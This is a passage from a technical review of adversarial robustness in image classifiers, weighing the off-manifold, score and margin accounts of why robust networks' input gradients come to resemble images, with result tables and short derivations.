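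This study shows no decline at the robust end, but it does not test excessive robustness. The best RobustBench networks rank highly because of better training methods, designs and data as well as the attack radius, and a network with poor accuracy would not be among them. Training on generated images could also have made the gradients more image-like without increasing robustness.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, compared 38 models, including large convolutional networks, vision transformers and models that process both images and text. They extracted edges from each image and from the signs of its loss gradient, and measured how well the two sets of edges matched. They then checked how often this score ranked two models in the same order as their accuracy under attack, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

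| Group of models | Agreement, face photographs | Agreement after shuffling gradient pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 13 classifiers, ℓ₂ attacks | 97% | 89% |
| 14 classifiers, ℓ∞ attacks | 87% | 80% |
| 7 vision-language models | 80% | 56% |
| 5 large vision-language models | 76% | 34% |

Shuffling reduced agreement, which Wang and colleagues interpret as evidence that the gradient's spatial structure matters. But agreement for the two groups of ordinary classifiers stayed at 80% or more, even though shuffling destroys any match with the image. On these photographs, most of the method's advantage over guessing for those classifiers must therefore come from something other than that match. One possible source is gradient length, because some versions of the score discard gradient entries below a fixed size.

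The method was less reliable within families of vision transformers than within families of convolutional networks, and the transformers' gradients looked patchy. The method also usually ranked the most robust of the seven vision-language models fifth. Nobody appears to have repeated Srinivas and colleagues' full set of curves on vision transformers or on networks trained with synthetic data.

### When the radius is too large

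Robust training can be so strong that a network doesn't learn to classify. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove that beyond some perturbation radius, a linear classifier's adversarial loss is lowest when all its weights are zero, which makes its output the same for every image.

A two-class example shows why. Let f(x) = w·x, let y be +1 or −1, and let m be the average of yx over the training images. With equally common classes, m is half the difference between the class means. An ℓ₂ attack of radius ε lowers the margin y(w·x) by ε‖w‖. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−margin)) is convex, so its average is at least the loss at the average margin, w·m − ε‖w‖. If that margin is zero or negative, the loss is at least log 2, which w = 0 already achieves. Any classifier that beats the constant one must therefore satisfy

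cos(w, m) > ε / ‖m‖

No w can do so once ε reaches ‖m‖.

Just below that radius, the inequality forces the gradient w to point almost exactly along m, even as its length shrinks to zero. For the two thin Gaussian classes with means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), the tangent fraction approaches 0.995 before the gradient collapses at a radius of about 1.005. Excessive strength therefore need not make a gradient less tangent before the classifier fails. For photographs, however, the difference between two class means is a blurry pattern that is the same for every image, so it would probably match the score at any particular image poorly.

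*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a related failure. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. When trained with small perturbations, it learns to attend to the patches that carry the signal. Moderate perturbations suppress this learning, so attention stays almost uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. A linear model's gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot highlight where the object is.

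Liu and colleagues observed similar problems in experiments with deep networks, which their theorem does not cover. With a large radius, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 stayed close to its random starting weights early in training, and its weights had still not settled by the end. In narrow networks, every unit in a layer could also become inactive for all training images, leaving a constant classifier.

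The gradient at the original image can also become less representative of the gradients around it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports the cosine between successive input gradients along an attack path. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.758 for a network trained with a radius of 0.1 but only 0.198 for one trained with 0.2, though it rose later in the attack. This statistic compares gradients with each other, not with a score or a tangent space, but it suggests that a single gradient at a clean image may be a poor summary of a strongly robust network.

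### Confounds and controls

Because so much else changes when robust training is extremely strong, the decline in similarity is weak evidence that excessive robustness itself harms alignment. The decline is repeatable across ten random seeds, but the same confound affects every seed.

Robust training shortens the gradient, which can make irregularities left over from training a larger share of it. Suppose a gradient has a meaningful part of length 10 and an unrelated, perpendicular part of length 0.5. Its cosine with the meaningful part is 0.999. If robust training shrinks the meaningful part to 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the cosine falls to 0.20. Rescaling the gradient for LPIPS removes the change in length, but the irregularities stay just as large relative to the meaningful part.

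Averaging the ten seeds' gradients at each image is a simple control. If the irregularities differ randomly between networks, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about √10, and the cosine in the example would rise from 0.20 to 0.53. A decline that remained after averaging would be more likely to reflect what the networks had learned.

Flatness also complicates tests of the margin account, because a network can resist small changes without its gradient becoming more aligned with the image. Walker and colleagues' robustness theorem includes a condition that excludes constant functions. They argue that ordinary weight decay encourages networks to meet this condition, because it limits the constant part of the output and forces networks to classify using their gradients. A strong gradient penalty discourages networks from meeting it.

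**Confidence.** Srinivas and colleagues measured changes in probabilities, which depend on confidence as well as on the logits. For two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that robust CIFAR-10 networks have 60–70% confidence on images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. In the two-class formula, when confidence falls from 95% to 65%, the probability becomes 4.8 times as sensitive to the same change in logits. The logits' sensitivity could therefore fall a lot over the flat part of the on-manifold curve. Measuring differences between logits as well would show whether it does. The ratio r avoids this problem for small noise.

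A less accurate network may have less meaningful gradients, however robust it is, because it has learned less about the classes. Restricting the comparison to images that every network classifies correctly would partly control for this. Another control would be to compare an excessively robust network with a standard one whose training was stopped early, when it had the same accuracy.

Wrong predictions could also affect the ImageNet-64 comparison directly. Srinivas and colleagues used the gradient for the predicted class, but they do not say whether the diffusion model received the predicted label or the true one. If it received the true label, the gradient and the score would refer to different classes more often as accuracy fell.

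**Learning rate.** Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the increase in λ when they used large penalties on gradient norm or smoothness. They do not mention training these networks for longer, so the networks with the largest penalties may have been undertrained. Undertraining cannot fully explain the decline in similarity, because similarity also declined with noise training and adversarial training, for which they report no reduction in learning rate.

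Results at a given radius can also depend on the training schedule. Liu and colleagues increased the radius gradually from zero instead of using its full value from the start. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a final radius of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%, while accuracy under PGD stayed at about 44%. Part of the accuracy loss in a sweep can therefore come from difficult optimisation rather than from the radius itself.

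One could test this explanation by repeating the runs at the largest radii, raising the radius gradually within each run and training to convergence. If the peak in similarity moved to a larger radius or disappeared, failed training would explain at least part of the original decline.

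## Training classifiers to have aligned gradients

Comparisons of standard and robust networks show that alignment and robustness occur together, but not whether one causes the other. One test is to train a network so that its gradients point in a chosen direction, without the usual robust training, and then attack it.

### A penalty on the gradient's direction

Ganz and colleagues add a term to the cross-entropy loss L that compares the logit gradient of each class i with a target direction g(x, i):

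L + λ Σᵢ [1 − cos(∇fᵢ(x), g(x, i))]

The bracket is 0 when the gradient points in the target direction and 2 when it points the opposite way. The network trains only on ordinary images, never on attacked ones. Ganz and colleagues also avoided copying the gradients of an existing robust network, because those would depend on earlier adversarial training. They tried four targets:

- **One image:** the direction from x to a single arbitrary training image of class i.
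- **Class mean:** the direction from x to the average training image of class i.
- **Nearest neighbour:** the direction from x to the closest of a limited sample of images of class i.
- **Score difference:** the conditional minus the unconditional score of a diffusion model, at a moderate noise level.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* tests its networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. Penalizing gradients could cause gradient masking, where the gradients mislead an attack even though the network is still vulnerable. The paper notes that AutoAttack gets past such masking in practice, though it cannot certify that a network is robust.

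The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT). The attacks have a radius of 0.5 in ℓ₂ and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, ℓ₂ | ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | ViT, clean | ViT, ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| One image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% | 78.1% | 15.5% |
| Class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% | 79.0% | 13.7% |
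| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% | 79.0% | 13.9% |
| Score difference | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ₂ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% | 72.8% | 43.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% | 62.2% | 42.8% |

Every target made the ResNet-18 far more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. ℓ₂ adversarial training still did better than the score difference on both clean images and ℓ₂ attacks. On the transformer, the score difference did better than adversarial training and also raised clean accuracy. Ganz and colleagues attribute the rise to regularization, since transformers easily overfit a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

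The transformer figures are somewhat uncertain. For the score difference, Ganz and colleagues' conference slides list 81.3% clean accuracy and 57.8% accuracy under attack, several points lower than in the paper. The paper's tables don't include variation across random seeds, and no one appears to have published an independent replication.

The penalty also worked on other datasets. The next table shows results for a ResNet-18, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks.

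| Dataset | Standard | Class mean | Score difference | Adversarial, ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 82.6% / 0.0% | 70.7% / 58.9% | 74.8% / 66.0% | 55.0% / 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% / 0.0% | 58.9% / 19.9% | 55.9% / 29.3% | 58.1% / 30.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.2% / 2.4% | 50.0% / 19.2% | 57.4% / 25.2% | Not reported |

Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data, and STL has only 5,000 training images, so its poor result on STL is not surprising. Accuracy under attack is high on STL partly because the images have nine times as many pixels as those of CIFAR-10, so an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 allows only a third as much change per pixel.

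The penalised networks were also fairly robust to stronger attacks. When the ℓ₂ radius on CIFAR-10 was doubled from 0.5 to 1, the ResNet-18 trained with score differences kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the one adversarially trained at 0.5. It was also more accurate under salt-and-pepper noise (42.6% against 29.9%) and Gaussian blur (51.5% against 28.0%). Neither attack uses gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain these two differences.

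Ganz and colleagues trained networks using score differences at several values of λ. At larger values, the networks were more robust, and large targeted attacks on them produced images that looked more like the target class. Testing several values gives better evidence than a single comparison, but they judged alignment by eye rather than by measuring cosine similarity on test images. Adding the penalty to existing robust training also improved robustness. For a ResNet-18 with ℓ₂ adversarial training, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points under ℓ₂ attacks and 3.9 points under ℓ∞ attacks, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

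### The two-dimensional toy

Ganz and colleagues illustrated the method with points on the line x₂ = 2x₁, where each class forms three clusters that alternate with those of the other class. A small network trained with cross-entropy classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line, and PGD with a radius of 15 reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Training with nearest-neighbour targets again gave perfect accuracy on clean points, and 75.5% under attack. The attack was a fair test because neighbouring clusters of different classes are about 45 apart along the line, three times the attack radius.

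The nearest neighbour of any point is also on the line, so the penalty trains the gradient to be exactly tangent to it. Ganz and colleagues describe this as faithfulness to the known manifold. But the score at any point on the line also lies along it, and so does the vector x, because the line passes through the origin. The toy example therefore shows that turning the gradient can move the boundary away from the data, but it cannot distinguish between the off-manifold, score and margin accounts.

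### Why a crude target can work

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the class mean gave 85% of the ℓ₂ accuracy that the score difference gave, even though the class mean is only a blurry average of thousands of photographs. This weakens the claim that a classifier needs an accurate score to be robust.

The class mean is not unrelated to the score, however. Suppose a logit is

fᵢ(x) = −c‖x − rᵢ‖²/2

where rᵢ is the mean of class i. Its gradient is c(rᵢ − x), which is exactly the class-mean direction, and exp fᵢ is a round Gaussian density centred on rᵢ. The class-mean target is therefore the score of a very poor density model. It is also the direction that the class-conditional score approaches at very high noise.

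The one-image target provides stronger evidence against the score account. An arbitrary photograph of a ship gives little information about the density of ships, yet this target did about as well as the class mean under ℓ₂ attacks and slightly better under ℓ∞ attacks.

In the Gaussian model above, x cancels from the difference between two logits:

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = c(rᵢ − rⱼ)·x + constant

The predictions then depend on a fixed pattern, the difference between two representative images. For photographs, this pattern consists mostly of large, smooth variations, which an attacker can alter only by changing the image a lot. A network that matched the target perfectly everywhere would base each logit only on the distance to one image, which would hardly be enough for 81% accuracy. The trained network must therefore match the target only partly, or only near the training images.

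The earlier example of two thin Gaussian classes, with means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), shows how such a target can help. The best classifier's gradient points along (1, 10), and its boundary is 0.20 from each class mean. A classifier whose gradient points along the difference between the means, (1, 0.1), has its boundary 1.00 from each mean, but its error rate is 7 in 10,000 rather than 4 in 1,000,000. Here the second classifier is more robust because its gradient departs from the true posterior gradient.

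A score difference at moderate noise departs from that gradient too. With a noise variance of 0.1, it points roughly along (10, 2), which also puts the boundary 1.00 from the means. This target may therefore succeed as much because the data is blurred as because the diffusion model is accurate.

Another result suggests that the exact score is unnecessary. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* describes Ganz and colleagues' gains on Tiny ImageNet as small and reports much stronger gains on the full ImageNet dataset from aligning gradients with the edges in the image. An image's edges do not depend on the class being considered, so they cannot be a class-conditional score. Because the two results come from different datasets, they do not directly show which target works better.

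Some of the evidence favours the score difference over simpler targets. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it gave at least 10 points more accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than any simple target. On the vision transformer, it reached 61% under ℓ₂ attacks, compared with only 14–15% for the simple targets. But the penalty weight on the transformer was 3 for the score difference and 0.1 for the simple targets. Ganz and colleagues chose the best weight for each target, and they suggest that better targets tolerate larger weights. Results for every target at every weight would show how much of the gap comes from the target itself.

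The success of the score difference is also not direct support for the score account. The loss applies this target to the logit gradients, although the score difference estimates the gradient of log p(i|x). For any classifier,

Σᵢ pᵢ ∇log pᵢ = Σᵢ ∇pᵢ = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. If the logit gradients matched the target exactly, including its length, their probability-weighted sum would be zero. That sum is the score of the network's implicit density of images, so the implicit density would be flat. The cosine ignores length, so real networks need not reach this point, but the target gives them no reason to learn which images are probable.

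### Could shorter gradients explain the gain?

A small attack of length ε changes the difference between two logits by at most about ε‖∇(fᵢ − fⱼ)‖. The distance to the boundary is therefore approximately

(fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖∇(fᵢ − fⱼ)‖

Any training that makes a network more robust to small attacks has to shrink its gradient relative to its logit gap. It is less clear whether alignment itself causes this or whether many other constraints on the gradient would have the same effect.

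Ganz and colleagues argue that their test is not circular because the penalty concerns the gradient's direction and not its length. Shrinking the whole gradient does leave the cosine unchanged, but training can also raise the cosine by shrinking only the part perpendicular to the target. Suppose a gradient has a part of length 1 along the target and a part of length 10 perpendicular to it, which gives a cosine of 0.10. Reducing the perpendicular part to 1 raises the cosine to 0.71 and makes the gradient seven times shorter. Lengthening the part along the target to 10 instead gives the same cosine but a longer gradient, and the loss does not distinguish between the two changes.

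Ganz and colleagues do not report gradient lengths, so they do not control for this explanation. Two additional experiments would help:

- **Matched length.** Train a network with an ordinary gradient-norm penalty until its ratio of logit gap to gradient length matches that of an aligned network. If AutoAttack does equally well against both, the direction adds little.
- **Meaningless targets.** Replace each class's representative image with a fixed random pattern that is as smooth as a photograph. If the network becomes nearly as robust, the representative does not need to resemble the class.

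### Training for and against score matching

Srinivas and Fleuret had already tried to change the implicit density itself. Their method, score matching, fits a model's score s(x) to the data's score t(x) without knowing t(x). In one dimension, the mean squared difference is

½E[(s − t)²] = ½E[s²] − E[st] + constant

Since t = p′/p, the middle expectation is E[st] = ∫ s p′ dx. Integration by parts turns this into −E[s′], provided the density vanishes at the ends. The objective is therefore ½E[s²] + E[s′], which requires only samples of the data. For a classifier, s is the logit gradient, and the objective becomes

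E[½‖∇fᵢ(x)‖² + trace ∇²fᵢ(x)]

The first term is an ordinary gradient-norm penalty. The second is the sum of the logit's second derivatives, and lowering it puts real images on peaks of the implicit density. To save compute, Srinivas and Fleuret estimated this sum from the average change in the logit when they added a little noise to the image. They also added a small penalty on the square of the estimate, because training was otherwise unstable.

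They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with this objective, with a gradient-norm penalty alone, and with "anti-score-matching", which raises the second derivatives up to a limit. To measure gradient quality, they generated images of a class by starting from random inputs and following each network's logit gradient. The GAN-test score is the percentage of these images that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class.

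| Training | Clean accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradients of the networks trained with score matching and the norm penalty also looked clearer, while those from anti-score-matching were the noisiest. Srinivas and Fleuret found the same ordering when they deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured the remaining accuracy. They then used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to delete from the inputs of the same standard network. The gradients of the score-matched and norm-penalised networks identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. These gradients may therefore reflect which pixels are informative in the images more than how a particular network makes its decisions.

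Training in both directions provides stronger evidence than a correlation would. Anti-score-matching made the gradients worse but reduced accuracy less than score matching did, so lost accuracy alone cannot explain noisy gradients. But raising second derivatives also makes the network's output rougher, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a bad density from that of a rough function.

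The norm penalty is also hard to reconcile with the score account. By itself, it does not fit any density, and a gradient of zero minimises it. Yet in the main experiment it gave better samples than the full score-matching objective. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that norm-penalised networks model the density without being explicitly trained to, but they do not settle why. Alternatively, high GAN-test scores may mostly reflect smooth gradients.

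The norm penalty's lead may not hold after tuning. Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of the score-matching and stability weights. One reached a GAN-test score of 85.64% with 75.37% clean accuracy, better than the norm penalty, for which they report only one weight. However, the results were erratic. Seven of the 20 combinations scored below the standard network, including one with 71.37% clean accuracy and a GAN-test score of 40.72%.

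Srinivas and Fleuret did not run adversarial attacks on these networks, so their experiment addresses only whether density training improves gradients. Ganz and colleagues tested whether aligned gradients improve robustness.

### Penalties that use only the tangent space

Training can also align a classifier's gradients with the whole tangent space instead of a single direction. Peng and colleagues trained face classifiers with a loss that rewarded a large tangent fraction, using tangent spaces from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They started from a FaceNet that recognised 100 celebrities, trained it for 30 more epochs with this loss, and saved checkpoints along the way.

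This experiment tests whether alignment makes a classifier leak private data. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a classifier's gradients to reconstruct faces from its training data. The last column gives the percentage of reconstructions that a separate network recognised as the right person.

| Network | Tangent fraction | Test accuracy | Inversion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
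| A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

As the tangent fraction rose, the gradients looked more like faces and test accuracy fell. Inversion became slightly easier and then harder, and Peng and colleagues found the same pattern with another network, IR152. They did not test whether tangent gradients make a classifier more robust to adversarial attacks.

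The loss of accuracy may not be entirely due to alignment, because the networks with higher tangent fractions had also trained for longer, at a fixed learning rate. A simple control would be to continue the original training for the same 30 epochs without the alignment term.

The penalty itself also has a problem. To save computation, Peng and colleagues apply it to the sum of all the logit gradients, not to each one. They justify this with a false inequality, under which the sum can be no more tangent than the separate gradients are on average. For example, if the first coordinate is tangent and the second normal, two logits with gradients (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) each have a tangent fraction of 0.10, but the sum of their gradients, (0.2, 0), has a tangent fraction of 1. The predictions depend only on the difference between the logits, and the gradient of that difference, (0, 2), is entirely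 normal.

A network could therefore raise the rewarded fraction by adding the same function to every logit, without changing the softmax output. Peng and colleagues also found better alignment during the inversion attack, but that attack maximises a single logit, which also depends on the added function. Measuring the tangent fraction of the cross-entropy gradient would show whether the part that determines predictions had become more tangent.

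Bell also tested robustness after tangent training on a simpler problem, using MNIST digits projected onto a flat subspace built from 28 principal components, so that the tangent space was known exactly. Bell trained networks with two hidden layers on these digits. The added loss was the gradient's length divided by the length of its tangent part, which is the reciprocal of the tangent fraction. *Persistent Classification* (2024), the paper version of this work, gives an accuracy of 92% for a standard network on the projected digits.

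The tangent penalty and adversarial training both made gradients more tangent to the manifold than standard training did, and the penalty did so slightly more. But the penalty improved robustness only slightly, and much less than adversarial training did. *Persistent Classification* concludes that the penalty's gain against PGD was too small to call the network robust. Combining the penalty with adversarial training improved robustness further against a single-step attack, but not against PGD. *Persistent Classification* hypothesizes that a linear description of the manifold protects only against linear attacks.

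A simpler explanation is that a tangent gradient can still be long. If the penalty removed the normal part of a gradient with tangent fraction T and left the tangent part unchanged, the gradient's length would shrink to T times its original value. For T = 0.7, the distance to the boundary would grow by only about 40%. The ratio in the loss also falls if the tangent part grows, but a larger tangent part makes the network more sensitive to changes along the manifold. An attacker can exploit that sensitivity, since PGD can move an image within the 28-dimensional subspace as well as out of it.

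## Which findings separate the explanations

Most of the experiments so far tested the off-manifold account or the score account. Under the margin account, gradients should instead align with the image itself, and two groups have measured how closely they do.

### How far the gradient points towards the image

Etmann and colleagues define alignment as the length of the image's projection onto the direction of the gradient:

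α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

This is the length of the image times the absolute cosine. For a linear classifier without a bias term, this product equals the distance to the decision boundary.

The equality also holds in deep ReLU networks without bias terms. Let f be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of its closest rival. Multiplying the image by a positive number a multiplies f by a as well. Differentiating f(ax) = a f(x) with respect to a, at a = 1, gives

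x·∇f(x) = f(x)

The linearised distance to the boundary, f/‖∇f‖, is therefore identical to α, however the network was trained. Measuring both in such a network adds no information. Real networks do have biases, which add a term β that stays constant near the image, so f(x) = x·∇f(x) + β and

linearised distance ≤ α + |β| / ‖∇f‖

How well alignment tracks robustness then depends on β.

Etmann and colleagues tested this with gradient-norm regularization. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven penalty weights from 10⁴ to 10⁷. For each network, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary on 1,000 images, using three attacks and the linear formula. The formula's estimates agreed closely with those from the most elaborate attack.

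Across networks, median alignment mostly rose with median distance. This held over the whole ImageNet range, but on MNIST median alignment levelled off once the median distance reached about 2.4, at about the point where the constant term began to dominate f. Across the images of a single network, distance and alignment were strongly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet at any penalty weight.

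The ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance turns the gradient towards the image. Etmann and colleagues also report that the median signed projection on ImageNet was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The rise in median alignment therefore reflects a wider spread of projections on both sides of zero.

Smoother gradients would also widen the spread. Suppose nearly all of a photograph's squared length lies in the smoothest sixteenth of the possible patterns. A random direction among those patterns is unrelated to the photograph, yet its typical cosine with the photograph is four times that of a random direction in pixel space. The mismatched-pair control proposed earlier would show how much of the rise comes from smoother gradients.

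Etmann and colleagues instead suggest that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more nearly linear. As evidence, they report that the median size of x·∇f rose from about 40% of the median size of f to almost 100%. But two medians can match even if the quantities are unrelated from image to image, and the lack of correlation suggests that these were unrelated.

The margin relation also requires very little alignment on photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 30 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The ResNet-18 that Ganz and colleagues trained adversarially kept 60.8% accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks of radius 0.5 and 18.8% at radius 1, so its median distance to the boundary lies between those radii. In a network without biases, this would correspond to a cosine of 0.02 to 0.03 between the gradient and the image, while random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.014. A cosine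 of 0.03 puts about 0.1% of the gradient's squared length along the image, which is too little to see. A network with biases can have a larger cosine, but the relation does not require it.

An MNIST image has a length of only about 9, so a distance of 2.4 corresponds to a cosine of more than 0.25. The margin relation could therefore explain some visible resemblance in MNIST digits, but the resemblance in photographs must have another cause.

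### Normal alignment

Walker and colleagues stack the gradients of all the logits into a Jacobian J, with one row per class, and find its top singular direction, the direction in pixel space in which the outputs change fastest. Their statistic is the absolute cosine between this direction and the image, averaged over the training set. The cosine equals 1 when every row of J is a multiple of the image.

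The first theorem concerns sparse data, meaning that the model can change its loss on one training image without affecting the others. Near a training image x, the output is Jx + b, where J is the Jacobian and b is an offset. Any component of J's rows perpendicular to x makes J larger without changing Jx. If training limits the combined size of J and b, the best solution therefore has every row of J parallel to x.

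The second theorem concerns robustness. Let W be the difference between the gradients of the correct logit and another logit, and let c be the difference between their offsets. The linearised distance to the boundary between the two classes is

|W·x + c| / ‖W‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + |c| / ‖W‖

The projection of x onto W reaches its maximum, ‖x‖, only when W is parallel to x. Walker and colleagues cap the last term because otherwise a nearly constant classifier would appear arbitrarily robust. Under that cap, the classifier from their first theorem has the largest possible linearised distance.

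This maximum can exceed any distance a real classifier could achieve, because the theorem's linear approximation does not account for the other training inputs. In the smallest dataset of Shah and colleagues, each input contains a single +1 or −1 among its first five numbers. The input with +1 in first place and the input with −1 in second place are √2 apart, so a correct classifier cannot keep its boundary more than 0.71 from both. Yet the theorem gives a maximum of at least 1, the Euclidean norm of each input.

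On the same dataset, a classifier can have a large margin in its output while its boundary is close to the inputs in pixel space. The sum of the five numbers is a largest-margin classifier as Shah and colleagues define it, comparing outputs while limiting the size of the weights. Its boundary is only 0.45 from each input. The sum of the largest and smallest numbers also classifies every input correctly, and its boundary is 0.71 away. The leaky gradients of largest-margin networks are therefore not evidence against the margin account, which is about distance in pixel space.

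Walker and colleagues measured normal alignment in two experiments with images. In the first, they trained small fully connected networks on 2,000 MNIST images with random rotation, shifting and noise, and alignment fell as they increased the amount of augmentation. The noise by itself should have raised alignment, because it penalises sensitivity in directions perpendicular to the image, so the rotations and shifts probably caused the fall. In the second, they adversarially trained wide ResNets on subsets of CIFAR-10, and larger networks had higher alignment for the same amount of data.

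Neither experiment compares standard with robust training. The closest comparison uses tabular data and kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. A variant designed for normal alignment raised the statistic from 0.31 to 0.38 and lowered the success rate of attacks from 71.6% to 68.3%, but test accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. These changes are small and may not carry over to images.

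The augmentation result suggests how the margin and off-manifold accounts fit together. In both, a penalty removes sensitivity that isn't needed to keep the classification loss low. With few, isolated images, the network needs sensitivity only along each image. Rotated and shifted copies force it to control its output along more tangent directions, so the remaining gradient can spread over the tangent space. Measuring the tangent fraction in the same experiment would test this explanation. If it is right, the fraction should stay high while normal alignment falls.

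### When the image is a tangent direction

The margin and off-manifold accounts overlap because slightly brightening a photograph is roughly a tangent change, so a gradient that turns towards the image also turns towards the tangent space. This overlap matters less when the gradient turns only partly towards the image. If the tangent fraction is 0.22, adding a component that gives the gradient a cosine of 0.03 with the image raises the fraction only to about 0.222. The small alignment that the margin relation requires could therefore hardly change the tangent fraction on photographs.

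On the generated digits of MNIST32, adversarial training raised the tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68. If the added part of the gradient lay entirely along the image, the cosine between gradient and image would have to be about 0.6. In a network without biases, and with images of length about 9, that would put the decision boundary more than 5 from the image, over twice the distance at which alignment levelled off in the MNIST experiment. The gradient's turn towards the image is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, although nobody appears to have measured this cosine on MNIST32.

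The two accounts make opposite predictions when brightness is fixed. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, for example, a gradient aligned with the input is normal to the manifold.

### Findings against predictions

In the table, "predicted" means an account requires the finding, "compatible" means it allows the finding but doesn't require it, and "contradicted" means it rules the finding out.

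| Finding | Off-manifold account | Score account | Margin account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training raises the tangent fraction | Predicted: sensitivity to normal directions disappears | Compatible: a score can be tangent, but need not be | Compatible: the image is roughly tangent |
| Gradients come to resemble a diffusion model's score | Compatible: both can follow the object's outlines | Predicted: the logit gradient approximates the score | Compatible: a score at a clean image also contains its outlines |
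| Gradients lose their structure at extreme strength | Predicted: tangent sensitivity disappears too | Predicted: constant logits imply a flat density | Predicted: a constant classifier has no boundary |
| Robust gradients are weak on a fixed distractor | Predicted: no small change to it is tangent | Compatible: the score can be zero there | Contradicted if the gradient is parallel to the image |
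| Summed logit gradients resemble the score of all images | Compatible: the sum can be tangent | Compatible: the account concerns a weighted sum | Compatible: LPIPS may respond to shared outlines |
| Similarity to the score peaks at intermediate strength | Compatible: no position predicted | Compatible: no position predicted | Compatible: no position predicted |
| Distance and alignment are unrelated across ImageNet images | Compatible: no relation required | Compatible: no relation required | Contradicted: alignment should grow with distance |
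| A gradient-norm penalty gives better samples than score matching | Compatible: the penalty can remove normal sensitivity | Compatible: the penalty might improve the density indirectly | Compatible: the penalty can move the boundary away |
| Confident inputs span fewer dimensions in more robust networks | Compatible: no prediction far from the data | Compatible: class probabilities do not determine the density | Compatible: a more distant boundary can produce this |

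The findings contradict only the margin account, and both contradictions apply to strong versions of it. The findings don't rule out a weaker version, in which distance raises the cosine slightly on average. No finding contradicts the off-manifold account while supporting the score account, or the reverse.

### Why the likely discriminators fall short

Robust networks' weak gradients on the distractors in BlockMNIST and its letter version fit both a full class score and a posterior gradient, so they don't count against the score account. A full class score, unlike the posterior gradient, includes parts of the image that are irrelevant to the label, but these distractors change only in position. At low noise, an ideal denoiser returns such a distractor unchanged from a clean image, so the class score there is zero too.

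These findings count against a gradient parallel to the image, which would be nonzero in both blocks. If the two blocks have equal norm, a gradient confined to one of them has a cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with the image.

A varying distractor would also test whether tangency is enough to make gradients readable. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* gives another reason to doubt that tangency to the whole data manifold is enough. It argues that a search can stay on an image generator's manifold and still end at an adversarial example, particularly if the search measures distance by pixels or by a standard network's features.

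#### The position of the peak

Srinivas and colleagues recommend that robust training not exceed the robustness of the best possible classifier. If similarity to the score peaked exactly at that level of robustness, it would support their account. However, the reference's noise level can also determine where the peak falls.

In the earlier example of two thin Gaussian classes, a penalty weight λ turns the gradient as much as a noise variance σ² of the same size. With a reference at σ² = 0.01, the cosine between the classifier's gradient and the reference is 0.77 at λ = 0, 1 at λ = 0.01 and 0.83 at λ = 0.1. Alignment therefore peaks at an intermediate λ, which increases with σ, even though the classifier with λ = 0 is still the best for clean data.

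Repeating the sweep with references at several noise levels would show whether the same happens in deep networks. If the peak moved with σ, its position would be weak evidence of which network was closest to optimal.

#### The sign and the shared part

Beyond a class mean, the class score can point back towards the mean while the posterior gradient points further away from it, as in the earlier two-class example. No published study appears to have checked which of the two a robust network's logit gradient follows.

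In a two-class network, the training method may determine whether the logit gradient can reverse at the mean. If weight decay makes the last layer's two weight vectors sum to zero, the two logits are opposites up to a constant, and each logit gradient is half the log-odds gradient. A well-trained network's logit gradient then could not reverse at the mean in the two-class example, because a reversal would require a component shared by both logits.

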